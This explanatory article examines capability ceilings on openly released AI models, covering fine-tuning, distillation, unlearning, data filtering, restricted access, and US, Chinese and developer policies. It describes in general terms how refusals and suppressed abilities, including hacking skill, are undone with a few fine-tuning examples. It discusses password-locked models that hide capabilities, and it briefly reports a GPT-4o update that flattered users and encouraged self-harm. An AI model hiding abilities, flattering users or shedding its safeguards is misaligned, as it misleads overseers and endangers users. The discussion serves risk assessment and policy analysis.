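# Capability ceilings on openly released AI models, and whether they survive fine-tuning or reconstruction

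## What is a capability ceiling on an open-weight model?

A capability ceiling is a deliberate limit on what a publicly released AI model can do, either in general or in one field, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. Ceilings matter most for open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. A company that offers a model only through its own website can watch how people use it and shut out anyone who abuses it. Once the company publishes the model's weights, it can do neither, so any ability it wants to keep from the public has to be missing from the model before release. Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that in the autumn of 2026 Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI released models with reduced offensive cyber abilities, while China's Ministry of Commerce drafted a ban on exporting AI tools capable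 of attacking critical infrastructure. Whether such limits last depends on what outsiders can do with a model once they have it.

### Weights, fine-tuning and distillation

A language model is a very large calculation, and its weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine how the calculation runs. The developer sets them through training, in which software feeds text through the model, compares its prediction of each next word with the actual word, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of words, the trained weights are saved in a file, and anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model. A closed model stays on the developer's servers, and users can only send requests and receive answers.

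*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, notes that most releases loosely called "open source" are only open-weight, because the developers keep the training data and pipeline private. This matters for capability ceilings because an outsider who finds a gap in the model cannot simply rerun the original training with the gap filled, and has to work from the released weights.

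The usual way to do that is fine-tuning, which resumes training on a small set of new examples. It takes little computing power because the model already has grammar, general knowledge and most of its skills, and the examples only have to shift them. A hospital can fine-tune a model on clinical notes, but the same model can also be fine-tuned on answers that its developer trained it never to give. According to the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), fewer than 100 examples can be enough to reverse the techniques that developers use to make open-weight models resist misuse.

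Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. DT Next's *AI Hegemony* describes the commercial version as querying a rival model millions of times and copying its behaviour. Anthropic and OpenAI have accused the Chinese firm DeepSeek of doing this. Closed models can be distilled too, because distillation requires only a model's answers, not its weights.

A developer that regrets releasing an open-weight model can do little more than take the file down, which slows its spread but does nothing about existing copies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot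 do the same for gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it released in August 2025. When the paper was written, people were downloading it more than 3 million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 still circulates widely, although its distributors pulled it after people discovered that it could produce child sexual abuse material, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*.

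Monitoring fails for much the same reason. The model runs on the user's own machine, and any filter the developer supplies is a separate program that the user can choose not to run. Users also don't all need the skill to modify a model. Tse and colleagues point out that one professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the altered version for ordinary users to download and run. A ceiling therefore has to hold against the most skilled group willing to share its work, which is much harder than holding against the typical downloader.

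### Four ways to impose a ceiling

The simplest way to impose a ceiling is to release a smaller or older model and keep the best one private. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models*, a guide from December 2025, lists open Qwen models from Alibaba at nearly every size up to 235 billion parameters, while the largest, Qwen3-Max, was not open-weight. Holding back the strongest model limits what the public can download whether the motive is safety or profit, and a company that sells access to that model has an obvious commercial reason not to release it.

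A developer can also train a model at full strength and then suppress one capability. The main family of techniques, called unlearning, trains the model further so that it no longer shows certain knowledge, for instance by penalising correct answers on the unwanted subject. This spares the developer from repeating the main training run, which is the expensive part, but an opponent can also carry out a short burst of training. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* states that current methods of this kind can easily be undone in minutes with dozens of training examples.

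Pretraining data filtering acts earlier, by removing the knowledge from the data before the model is trained on it. The Straits Times' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* describes a recent case, the Hy4 model of November 2026. Tencent said it had filtered out material on exploit development, reverse engineering and penetration testing, and limited the cybersecurity data to "defensive" content. Moonshot said it had removed cyber-related material from both the training text and the reinforcement-learning environments for its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. These environments are practice settings where a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Casper and colleagues warn that developers may discover a filter is poor only at the end of a long training run, and may then have to retrain the model from scratch.

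The remaining method is to keep the strong version behind a service. Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) gives the standard account of this method, in which a model is both information (a file that people can copy and inspect) and a tool, and a developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information. Anthropic has done roughly this with Mythos Preview, which only selected organisations may use, for defensive security work. Under rules DeepSeek published in December 2026, approval to offer a model on the company's website does not include permission to publish its weights, according to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026). A developer may also withhold the weights temporarily, as Z.AI did when it let vetted security partners examine its GLM-5.3 model before publishing the weights.

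Shevlane doubted that a trimmed release could substitute for controlled access. He argued that when the same know-how serves both good and bad ends, users cannot know enough for the good uses but too little for the bad ones. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers published without the final piece of code it needed to produce text, because they worried about offensive replies. People either could not use it or found substitute code online and could use it fully. Data filtering is more selective than withholding code, and Moonshot says that K3.1 Pro retains its general coding skills. Shevlane's objection still applies when good and bad uses depend on the same knowledge, and Casper and colleagues list offensive hacking and defensive security as a pair that filtering may not be able to separate.

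### General ceilings, domain ceilings and refusals

Releasing a smaller model usually produces a general ceiling, meaning the model is weaker at nearly everything. A domain ceiling lowers ability in one field and is meant to leave the rest intact. Kimi K3.1 Pro has a domain ceiling. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that on the company's internal test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, the released version scored 81.0% and a similar version without the restrictions scored 90.5%. Nobody outside the company has verified the figures. If they are accurate, the limit is modest, since the released model still beat its predecessor at the task. Moonshot said it aimed to avoid advancing the frontier of cyber capability with an open release, which is less demanding than making a model that is poor at hacking.

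A refusal differs from a capability ceiling because a model trained to decline certain requests may still be fully able to carry them out. Someone who removes the refusal gets the whole ability at once, without having to rebuild it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), refusals are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones because a malicious user can directly undo the earlier safety training.

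A refusal and a capability ceiling can look identical on a test. A model can score zero on questions about pathogens because it declines to answer or because it answers incorrectly. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend judging an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it through fine-tuning, rather than by how it behaves at release. By that standard, a refusal is almost no evidence of a ceiling, and a suppressed capability counts as one only to the extent that it stays suppressed after fine-tuning.

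### How much comes back, and at what price

To compare attempts at restoration one needs a common measure. The recovery fraction, R, is the share of the removed performance that an attempt brings back:

R = (score after restoration − capped score) / (original score − capped score)

Suppose the original model answers 64% of a test correctly, the developer's cap lowers the released version to 30%, and outsiders raise it back to 60%. Then R = (60 − 30) / (64 − 30) = 30/34, or about 0.88. R is 0 if the attempt recovers none of the lost accuracy and 1 if it recovers all of it. R can exceed 1 if the people restoring the model have better training material than its developer had.

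The fraction needs careful interpretation. A capped score of 30% could reflect considerable skill on a test without answer options, but on a four-option multiple-choice test it is only slightly above the 25% expected from blind guessing. R is also unstable when the gap between the original and capped scores is small. Moonshot's restrictions lowered the score by 9.5 points, so a two-point error in measuring a restored version would change R by about 21 percentage points, compared with about 6 in the worked example. The formula also requires the original score. Moonshot had an unrestricted version to test, but outsiders usually have only the model the developer released.

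More seriously, R means little without the recovery cost, which is the computing, data and skill that the restoration took compared with building the capability from scratch. Anyone with enough money can reach an R of 1 by training a comparable model from scratch, and that would not be evidence against the ceiling. Similarly, Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so a defence can at most make the work laborious.

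Experiments in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) illustrate, on a small scale, the difference between the fraction of a capability recovered and the amount of data needed to recover it. A password-locked model performs well only when the prompt contains a certain password, and otherwise imitates a weaker model. The researchers trained some 18-million-parameter models on a function-composition task with the lock in place from the start. They trained others at full strength first, then added the lock by fine-tuning. Both kinds eventually unlocked, so the two locks would look equally weak if judged only by the final R. But the models locked from the start needed two to four times as much data to reach the same level, though the number of demonstrations was small in either case.

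Researchers often report how many steps of fine-tuning a defence survives. Casper and colleagues estimate that even an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Suitable training data might be scarcer than time or money, but they consider it unclear how much of an obstacle that is.

### What restoration has to draw on

A result from information theory, the data-processing inequality, limits every attempt of this kind. Mutual information, written I(X;Y), measures in bits how much knowing Y reduces one's uncertainty about X. Suppose that Y derives from X, and that Z derives from Y alone, with no further contact with X. The usual notation is X → Y → Z, and the inequality is

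I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

The proof splits the information that Y and Z jointly hold about X in two ways, so that I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z), where the bar means "given". Since Z depends on Y alone, it adds nothing about X once Y is known, so I(X;Z|Y) is zero. I(X;Y|Z) cannot be negative, so I(X;Z) cannot exceed I(X;Y). For example, if X is a random four-digit number and Y is its first two digits, no program given only Y can produce the other two digits except by luck.

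Let X be the original capability, Y the released weights, and Z anything that an outsider makes from those weights. If Z is much better than the capped model, either the released weights still held some of the capability that the capped score did not show, or information entered from outside. If W is the outside source, the limit becomes I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y,W), and a good enough W can make up for everything the developer removed. W can include fine-tuning examples, a textbook pasted into the prompt, or feedback from a test environment in which the model practises. For civilian GPS users in the 1990s, W was a second receiver at a precisely surveyed spot, which they used to cancel the error that the United States had added to the signal.

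The inequality concerns information, which test scores measure poorly. A password-locked model can score like a weak model even though its weights contain all of a strong model's capabilities. Part of a restricted capability may also remain in related knowledge. For example, a model that is excellent at reading and writing code has much of what hacking requires, even if its training data included no mention of exploits.

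In practice, the data used to restore a capability shows whether the knowledge came from the model's weights or from the new training. Tse and colleagues cite research that broke leading unlearning methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. Those examples carry almost no information about the deleted subject, so the knowledge must have still been in the weights. If restoration instead takes a large amount of specialist text, the model is mostly learning the subject anew, and because of the ceiling, someone has at least had to find that text and pay for the training.

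### What a ceiling has to withstand

A capability ceiling may not hold if the released weights contain capabilities that the model does not display. This risk is greatest when the developer suppresses capabilities after training. A smaller model that the developer trained separately contains no trace of the larger one, though it may if it was distilled from the larger model's outputs.

The outputs of stronger models pose a different test of a capability ceiling. They are an unusually convenient form of outside information because they are already worked answers. A developer that has removed a capability from its own model's weights cannot control what another company's service will reveal about it.

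Users don't need to restore a capability missing from one open-weight model if they can download another that already has it. Researchers use the term marginal risk for the danger a release adds to that already present from available models and tools. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b before its release in August 2025 show how small that addition can be. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the model came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's best closed model on questions about the practical know-how behind biological threats, but that open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot performed comparably. Even if fine-tuning could not lift it, a ceiling on gpt-oss-120b in that field would have kept little from anyone willing to download another model.

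## What ceilings have governments considered?

A government that wants to cap open-weight models has to define the cap in terms a company can check before releasing a model. The United States has considered such limits since 2024, but neither its export rule of January 2025 nor its review framework of August 2026 restricted open-weight models. In October 2026 China published a draft that would require an export licence for the weights of its largest and strongest models. Companies that release their models openly would get licences almost automatically, so whether the draft acts as a ceiling depends largely on how officials apply it.

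### American advice and a short-lived export rule

In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, advised the government to monitor open-weight models closely but not to restrict them yet. In its *Recommendations*, the agency found too little evidence about their marginal risk to justify restrictions or to rule them out for good. It argued that a ban would worsen this lack of evidence because outside researchers could not study unreleased models.

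NTIA proposed that officials choose indicators of specific risks, set a threshold for each, and plan possible responses in advance for when a model crosses one. These responses ranged from banning distribution entirely to allowing public access only through a hosted service. NTIA expected such limits to burden open development heavily, require constitutional analysis, and work well only if other countries took a similar approach.

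The agency also named a quantity worth tracking, the "policymaking runway", the time between the best closed models gaining a capability and open-weight models matching it. Because released weights cannot be recalled, a restriction is most useful before open-weight models catch up, and closed models give early warning. If a closed model showed a dangerous capability in January and open-weight models usually caught up in nine months, officials would have until about October to study the risk and decide whether to impose a restriction.

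In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that applied export controls to model weights for the first time. Its new category, ECCN 4E091, covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations (single additions or multiplications). The rule exempted all published weights because the administration judged that the economic and social benefits of open-weight models still outweighed their risks.

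ECCN 4E091 also exempted any closed model less powerful than the strongest open-weight one, since people planning harm would have no reason to smuggle out a closed model when they could download a better one for free. Suppose the strongest open-weight model scored 60 and two closed models, both above the compute threshold, scored 55 and 70. Only the model at 70 would need a licence, and an open release scoring 72 would exempt that one too. The rule therefore used open releases to measure what was already available and put no ceiling on them, so the control on closed models loosened whenever open ones improved. The Commerce Department rescinded the rule in May 2025, as the newsletter ChinaTalk (2026) recounts.

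### What Washington discussed in 2026

President Trump signed an executive order on 3 June 2026 that required a framework for voluntary testing of advanced models before release, as Mitchell reported in *SCOOP* (2026). Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* (2026) reported that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told reporters the order also included "open-source scanning and deconfliction". He spoke of securing and strengthening America's open-source ecosystem rather than limiting it.

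The idea of a ceiling surfaced more directly on 13 July, when the Washington Post reported talks about streamlining American open releases up to the level of the leading Chinese open models. The reasoning resembles that of ECCN 4E091, except that the benchmark would apply to open releases themselves. An American model no stronger than what Moonshot or Alibaba already gives away adds little risk, so officials would have little reason to hold it up. Such a ceiling would rise with each stronger Chinese release, regardless of what models at the new level could do. On 14 July, an unnamed senior White House official signalled that further executive action on China-related concerns about open models remained possible. Semafor also reported that Reflection AI had recently pitched the administration on a new framework for open models.

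Another proposal reported that month targeted Chinese models. According to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, which relays New York Times reporting, the White House preferred to ban particular Chinese models on national security grounds rather than ban them all. The Times also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models, although OpenAI had signed an open letter against regulating open-weight AI. Both companies face price pressure from Chinese models, so their security arguments are hard to separate from their commercial interests. Such a ban would limit who in the United States may use a model, but it would not reduce the model's abilities or stop people elsewhere from downloading it.

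The July stories report talks, and none describes an adopted text. The framework that followed in August was further along, but the White House did not publish it, and public accounts rely on unnamed people who were briefed on it. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either phrase. Companies may submit such a model for a 30-day government review before release. During the review, they limit their employees' access to the model and log who uses it. The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it should be read as restricting them once they are released. On 4 August, administration officials told industry representatives that they might include open-weight models later, Mitchell reported.

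NTIA's point about timing would suggest giving priority to reviewing open models, since a company can still withdraw or patch a closed model after a bad surprise. Yet the government reviews closed models in advance. This may be because the framework depends on cooperation. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy said it was "never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3, since their developers don't need Washington's goodwill. For those models, the administration had considered other tools, including an order, discussed in 2025, that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. The Commerce Department had also considered using its Entity List, which would effectively cut off American access without a licence. All of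 these measures affect access to a model after its developer has decided how capable to make it.

### China's draft catalogue

China keeps a catalogue of technologies whose export it prohibits or restricts. On 16 October 2026, its Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed 40 additions, 23 of them in AI, and invited comments until 15 November (MOFCOM, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* [Announcement 48], 2026). According to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (JT&N, *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, 2026), six of the AI entries are proposed bans and 17 are proposed restrictions, under which exporters would need a licence.

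According to another law firm's summary, Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a large model would need a licence if it used at least 10^26 operations in training, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked in the global top ten on certain measures at the time of export. The requirement covers the weights and also key checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), source code, architecture design, and methods for training the model and running it quickly. Since an open-weight release leaves much of this private, a developer could give a model away and still need a licence to share the training code with a foreign partner. ChinaTalk reads the entry mainly as protection of intellectual property, which would explain why it covers engineering methods with no particular bearing on misuse.

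Other entries come closer to a domain ceiling. The draft would ban the export of AI-driven technology that generates malicious code and adapts it to escape detection, if the technology meets set thresholds and could be used to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. It would require a licence for AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities, which defenders need as much as attackers do, when performance exceeds specified benchmark results.

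Models trained on what Chinese regulators call "important data" would also need a licence, whatever their size or capability. The term means information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. JT&N describes two exceptions. One is for important data that anyone can lawfully obtain. The other is for models in which such data makes up no more than 0.1% of the training material, provided that the developer also meets several safety conditions.

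### How the draft treats open release

ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reprints MOFCOM's answers to journalists about how it would treat a company that offers a model with more than 2 trillion parameters abroad. The controls would not apply if foreign customers used the model through the company's website, app or programming interface, because the technology itself would not have left China. The company would need a licence to install the model on a foreign customer's servers. It could get an automatic licence to run the model on its own cloud abroad, where the ministry considers the risk easier to control.

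Publishing the weights also qualifies for an automatic licence, which the ministry describes as allowing export more or less on filing. The controls don't cover technology that is already in the public domain through open release or academic papers. People's Daily Online's *国产开源大模型参数规模冲击新高度* (2026) described Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July as the world's largest open model, with 2.8 trillion parameters. That is 40% above the size limit, but because its weights are already public, they would need no licence.

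As written, the draft would barely slow an ordinary open release. But developers would have to go through a ministry to publish a strong model, and the ministry could presumably stop granting licences automatically. Akin notes that the government has not yet released all the details of the easier procedures. These procedures also apply only to restricted technologies, so a company could not use them to publish anything covered by the ban on malicious-code technology. That ban is the draft's firmest limit on open-weight developers, and it covers the field in which Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot reduced their models' abilities that autumn.

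Under a part of Announcement 48 that took effect immediately, companies must register with MOFCOM before they export any of the listed technologies, including exports they had begun but not finished by 16 October. This requirement lasts until the revised catalogue comes into force. It applies when a company transfers ownership of a technology abroad, licenses it for foreign use or comes under foreign control, and MOFCOM may add other cases. Registration is separate from a licence, and ChinaTalk interprets it as a way for Beijing to collect data before settling the final rule.

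It is less clear whether a company has to register before it publishes weights. Open release is not on the list by name, but an open licence does permit people abroad to use the technology. The form also has a field for exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-sourcing. MOFCOM leaves exporters to judge whether the duty applies to them.

The catalogue still appeared to be a draft in early December. JT&N treated it as one on 17 November, two days after the comment period closed, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, still called the changes proposed. ChinaTalk points out that the delay gives companies a reason to release large models quickly, since the rule won't cover anything made public before it takes effect. The rule could also lead companies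 to make separate versions, with a full model for customers in China and a smaller one to publish for the rest of the world. They would have reason to do this mainly if automatic licences proved hard to get.

### Running one model through the tests

MiniMax, a developer in Shanghai, presented its M4 model on 3 December. According to Mediasat's *Китайская MiniMax представила ИИ-модель M4, оптимизированную для чипов Huawei, а не Nvidia* (2026), M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters but uses only 66 billion of them for each token (a word or fragment of a word). It is a mixture of experts, a type of sparse model that has many specialised parts and uses only a few of them for each token. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token.

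The difference matters for the compute test. A common rule of thumb puts the operations needed for the main training run at

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters active for each token and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The 6 arises because each active parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training software works out how to correct it.

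For M4, 6 × 66 billion is about 4 × 10^11 operations per token, so MiniMax would have had to train it on some 250 trillion tokens to reach 10^26. A dense model with the same 2.74 trillion parameters would reach 10^26 after about 6 trillion tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from 2024, on 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.8 × 10^25 operations. M4 would need roughly 96 trillion tokens to match that. Later training by reinforcement learning adds to the total, but M4 very probably falls below the threshold. The largest Chinese training runs as of October were also below it, at around 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the limit, according to ChinaTalk, which cited the research group Epoch AI.

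M4 meets the size test, with 37% more parameters than the limit. Its rank is harder to determine. MiniMax says M4 matches the best Chinese and open models on most tasks, which Bloomberg did not verify, but concedes that it noticeably trails the best foreign models. M4 might miss the top ten on a general leaderboard full of American closed models. But the draft also counts specialised capabilities, global usage, safety performance and training efficiency, and a top-ten place on any one of these could be enough.

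M4 would therefore need a licence because of its size alone, and an automatic licence would be available if MiniMax released the weights openly. The company hopes to release them within weeks, after safety checks. If it does so before the revised catalogue takes effect, the exclusion for public technology should cover the weights from then on.

### Compute, size and measured performance

Compute is a rough guide to capability, because more training usually produces a better model. MOFCOM said it had consulted international practice, and 10^26 is also the figure in President Biden's 2023 executive order and in California's SB 53. Compute understates the capability of sparse models, as M4 shows, and Chinese developers favour sparse designs because they are short of computing power. It can also understate the capability of distilled models. A model trained on a stronger model's answers can pick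 up abilities that took far more computing to create, but a count of its own training operations excludes those used to train the stronger model. Officials can't determine the total from the published weights, so they have to trust the developer or estimate it from what is known about the model.

The number of parameters is much easier to check, since anyone with the file can count them. ChinaTalk considers it the better guide to China's strongest models, but notes that size is a design choice. MiniMax could build a successor to M4 with 1.99 trillion total parameters and the same 66 billion active. It would do as much calculation per token as M4, but would probably store less knowledge, though perhaps not much less. The limit will still affect more companies if models keep growing. By ChinaTalk's count, only four Chinese models exceeded 2 trillion parameters in October. *China plans AI export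 curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Alibaba has announced plans for models of 5 to 10 trillion.

Any fixed size limit also goes out of date. NTIA cited Meta's Llama 3 8B, which beat the older Llama 2 70B on a number of benchmarks with about a ninth of the parameters. The 2023 executive order had defined the models of concern as having at least tens of billions of parameters, so it covered the older model but not the newer, stronger one. Size limits are even less suited to specialised models. Some AI tools for biological design have only hundreds of millions of parameters, thousands of times fewer than the Chinese limit, so a size rule would allow them whatever they could do.

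Parameter counts and training compute don't show whether a model's abilities have been limited in a particular domain. MiniMax says it weakened some of M4's cyber abilities for the public version and will offer a separate Cyber version to selected security researchers. The two versions presumably have the same number of parameters and used nearly the same amount of training compute, so a rule based on either measure would treat them alike. A government that wants to limit hacking ability in particular has to measure it, as the Chinese draft does by setting benchmark results for vulnerability discovery.

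Measured performance is the criterion closest to a ceiling's purpose, but a top-ten rule is an odd way to apply it because a model's rank, unlike a fixed score, depends on other models. If the fifteen strongest models could all do serious damage, five would fall outside the top ten for overall performance and escape the rule. A model can also drop out of the top ten without becoming less capable. Because the draft uses rank at the time of export, a company could wait to export its model until newer ones had pushed it down the list. The draft names no ranking body, and rankings often disagree. Some of its measures are unrelated to danger, so a mediocre model could need a licence because it was widely used, and another could need one because it ranked highly for safety.

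NTIA advised using compute and size as a first filter to pick out models that deserve closer examination, then judging those models on a wider range of evidence, including their performance on particular tasks. This approach relies mostly on the tests, and testing an open-weight model only as released is not enough. A developer could lower the model's score by releasing it before the last stage of training, and someone else could then complete the training.

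## What ceilings have AI developers set for themselves?

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a version with 124 million. In *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (2019), OpenAI explained that people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and automate spam. It released versions with 355 million parameters in May and 774 million in August, then published the full model in November.

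OpenAI and its partners used the intervals between releases to study what each larger version would add. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from three of the versions. The 355-million-parameter version averaged 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72, and the full model 6.91. The small gain between the last two made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. By November the company had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Its detector recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time, which OpenAI thought too unreliable to use without other checks.

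By then two recent computer science graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had already built a model of the same size. They published it in August 2019, having trained it with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They followed OpenAI's published description and gathered similar training text, rather than restoring anything from the small version. OpenAI had expected this, and had said in February that holding the model back would limit who could copy it at first and give others time to discuss the consequences. The ceiling delayed public access to a model of this size by about six months. It is hard to say whether the delay prevented any harm, since the Cornell ratings suggest that the full model was barely more persuasive than the version OpenAI had published in August.

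After GPT-2, OpenAI did not publish the weights of another language model until gpt-oss in August 2025. It postponed that release twice, the second time without setting a new date, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Delays Open Source Model Indefinitely*. Chief executive Sam Altman said the company needed time for more safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas", because it could not take the weights back once they were out. OpenAI had published small versions of GPT-2 while it studied the large one, but this time it published nothing until it had finished testing.

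### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek, known for models that anyone can download, published a risk policy on 3 December 2026 that sets conditions for withholding some of them. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over AI. DeepSeek will assess each model separately in these areas, so a model with a mediocre overall ranking can still face strict conditions because of one ability.

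IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* sets out the three levels. A model at L1 is weaker than the strongest open-weight model on comparable tests, and DeepSeek may publish its weights. A model at L2 matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but falls short of the global frontier. Before releasing it in any form, DeepSeek must analyse it against the company's "red lines" (the risks it considers unacceptable), apply strict safeguards and obtain explicit approval. Before publishing the weights, it must also test the model without guardrails and consider a staged release. A model at L3 has reached the global frontier, and its weights stay private unless DeepSeek shows an adequate safety margin and records its reasoning internally.

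If DeepSeek cannot show that margin, it may delay the release, substitute another version or limit particular abilities, according to Inc. Russia. It may still offer the full model through its own website.

Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 60 on a test of hacking ability and the best closed model scores 80. If DeepSeek trains a model that scores 55 and also trails the best open models in the other three areas, the model is at L1 and DeepSeek can publish it. If more training raises its hacking score to 70, the model moves to L2, which triggers the extra tests and approval. If still more training raises the score to 82, the model is at L3, even if it remains unremarkable in biology and persuasion, because frontier-level ability in any one area is enough.

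If DeepSeek cannot show a safety margin for the version that scores 82, it could publish the version that scores 70 and keep the stronger one on its servers. It could also try to lower the stronger model's hacking ability to 70 while preserving its other skills, as Moonshot says it did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Or it could wait for a rival to publish a stronger open-weight model. If one scoring 85 came out the following summer, the version at 82 would drop to L1 without any change to the model.

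That last result follows from comparing models with each other instead of with a fixed standard. This makes sense for marginal risk, since an attacker who can download the model at 85 gains little from another at 82. But it also lets DeepSeek publish the model at 55 even if 55 is enough to do serious damage. The reference point also tends to rise. Once DeepSeek publishes a model scoring 70, every later model below 70 counts as L1, both for DeepSeek and for any rival that adopts the same rule. A series of modest releases could therefore reach a level that nobody would have approved in one step, unless the L2 review stopped one of them.

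### Where the red lines come from

The L3 condition is the part of the policy that does not depend on rivals. Exame describes the safety margin as the gap between the risk remaining after safeguards and the level the company considers unacceptable. Both are matters of judgement, and Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026) quotes the policy as basing its red lines mainly on expert judgement and an emerging international discussion. Two careful teams could therefore examine the same model and disagree about whether the margin is adequate.

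Before deciding whether to release a model for download, DeepSeek will test it with the protections of its online service switched off. This is a sensible minimum, but Tse and colleagues recommend that testers also fine-tune the model, which makes the test harder to pass. If DeepSeek lowered a model's hacking score from 82 to 70 and a few hours of further training raised it again, a test that only removed the protections would miss the problem.

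L3 may also apply less often than its wording suggests. Transformer reported that in December 2025 DeepSeek described its V3.2 model as slightly behind the best American ones. Such a company would usually be at L2 or below, except in a field where it was unusually strong. How often L3 applies also depends heavily on which models count as the global frontier. Anthropic offers its most capable hacking model only to selected partners. If DeepSeek counts that model, its own models can become much more capable before reaching L3 than if it counts only publicly available ones.

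DeepSeek has set up an ethics committee to enforce the policy. It will have at least seven members, possibly including outside experts, and the company plans to review the policy at least once a year, according to Bnews' *DeepSeek công bố chính sách quản lý rủi ro AI*. But the company both makes the decision and keeps the record of it, so outsiders would have trouble telling a careful assessment from a careless one. DeepSeek has disclosed little about its testing in the past. In the South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says*, from September 2025, a person familiar with the matter said the company had evaluated such risks internally, but it announced no findings. Three months later, the documentation for V3.2 did not mention safety tests before release. Disclosing so little was normal among Chinese developers. Actualno cites an analysis by the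 research firm SemiAnalysis, which found published safety results for only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies.

The policy nonetheless changes DeepSeek's position. In July 2026 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that open release was an unshakeable principle, even for the strongest models, according to Russian-language accounts quoted in AiF's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?*. The December document still defends open weights and does not close any particular model. If DeepSeek does start closing models, safety may not be the only motive. Inc. Russia points out that corporate customers would then depend more on DeepSeek's paid cloud service, although they could also turn to open models from Alibaba or Moonshot.

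### Reducing one ability in Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic keeps all its strongest models on its own or its partners' servers instead of publishing them. It has still tried to limit what the public can get from them. In April 2026 it gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. About a week later it released Claude Opus 4.7 to everyone.

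Opus 4.7 was weaker than Mythos Preview at hacking. Anthropic wrote in the Opus 4.7 launch post that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities", that is, to lower the model's cyber ability more than its other abilities. Moonshot and Tencent applied the same kind of domain ceiling to their open models later that year.

Anthropic does not say in the post which method it used or how much difference it made. It also describes Opus 4.7 as less broadly capable than Mythos Preview, so the model would probably have been worse at hacking even without the experiment. Separating the two effects would require comparing Opus 4.7 with a version trained the same way but without the reduction. Moonshot published such a comparison for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which makes its claim more informative.

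In addition to the reduction, Anthropic added safeguards that detect and block requests suggesting dangerous cyber use, and invited security professionals with legitimate needs to apply to a verification programme. It presented the release as a trial of these safeguards on a less capable model, and eventually aims to release models as strong as Mythos to the public.

### One model, offered as Fable and Mythos

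Two months later, on 9 June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for selected users. Anthropic's system card, a technical report on the models' abilities and risks, describes them as two configurations of one new model. Both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. ITPro reported that customers who already had Mythos Preview could move to Mythos 5, and Anthropic said it would soon widen access through a programme for trusted users.

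When a customer asks Fable 5 for something in a high-risk part of biology or cybersecurity, Anthropic's software blocks the response and in most cases passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, according to Fortune (2026). In *GPS and the Limits of Control*, Porteous and Kaplan (2026) give the example of a request for working ransomware. They compare the arrangement to the old civilian GPS signal because both give the user a worse result while leaving the underlying capability intact.

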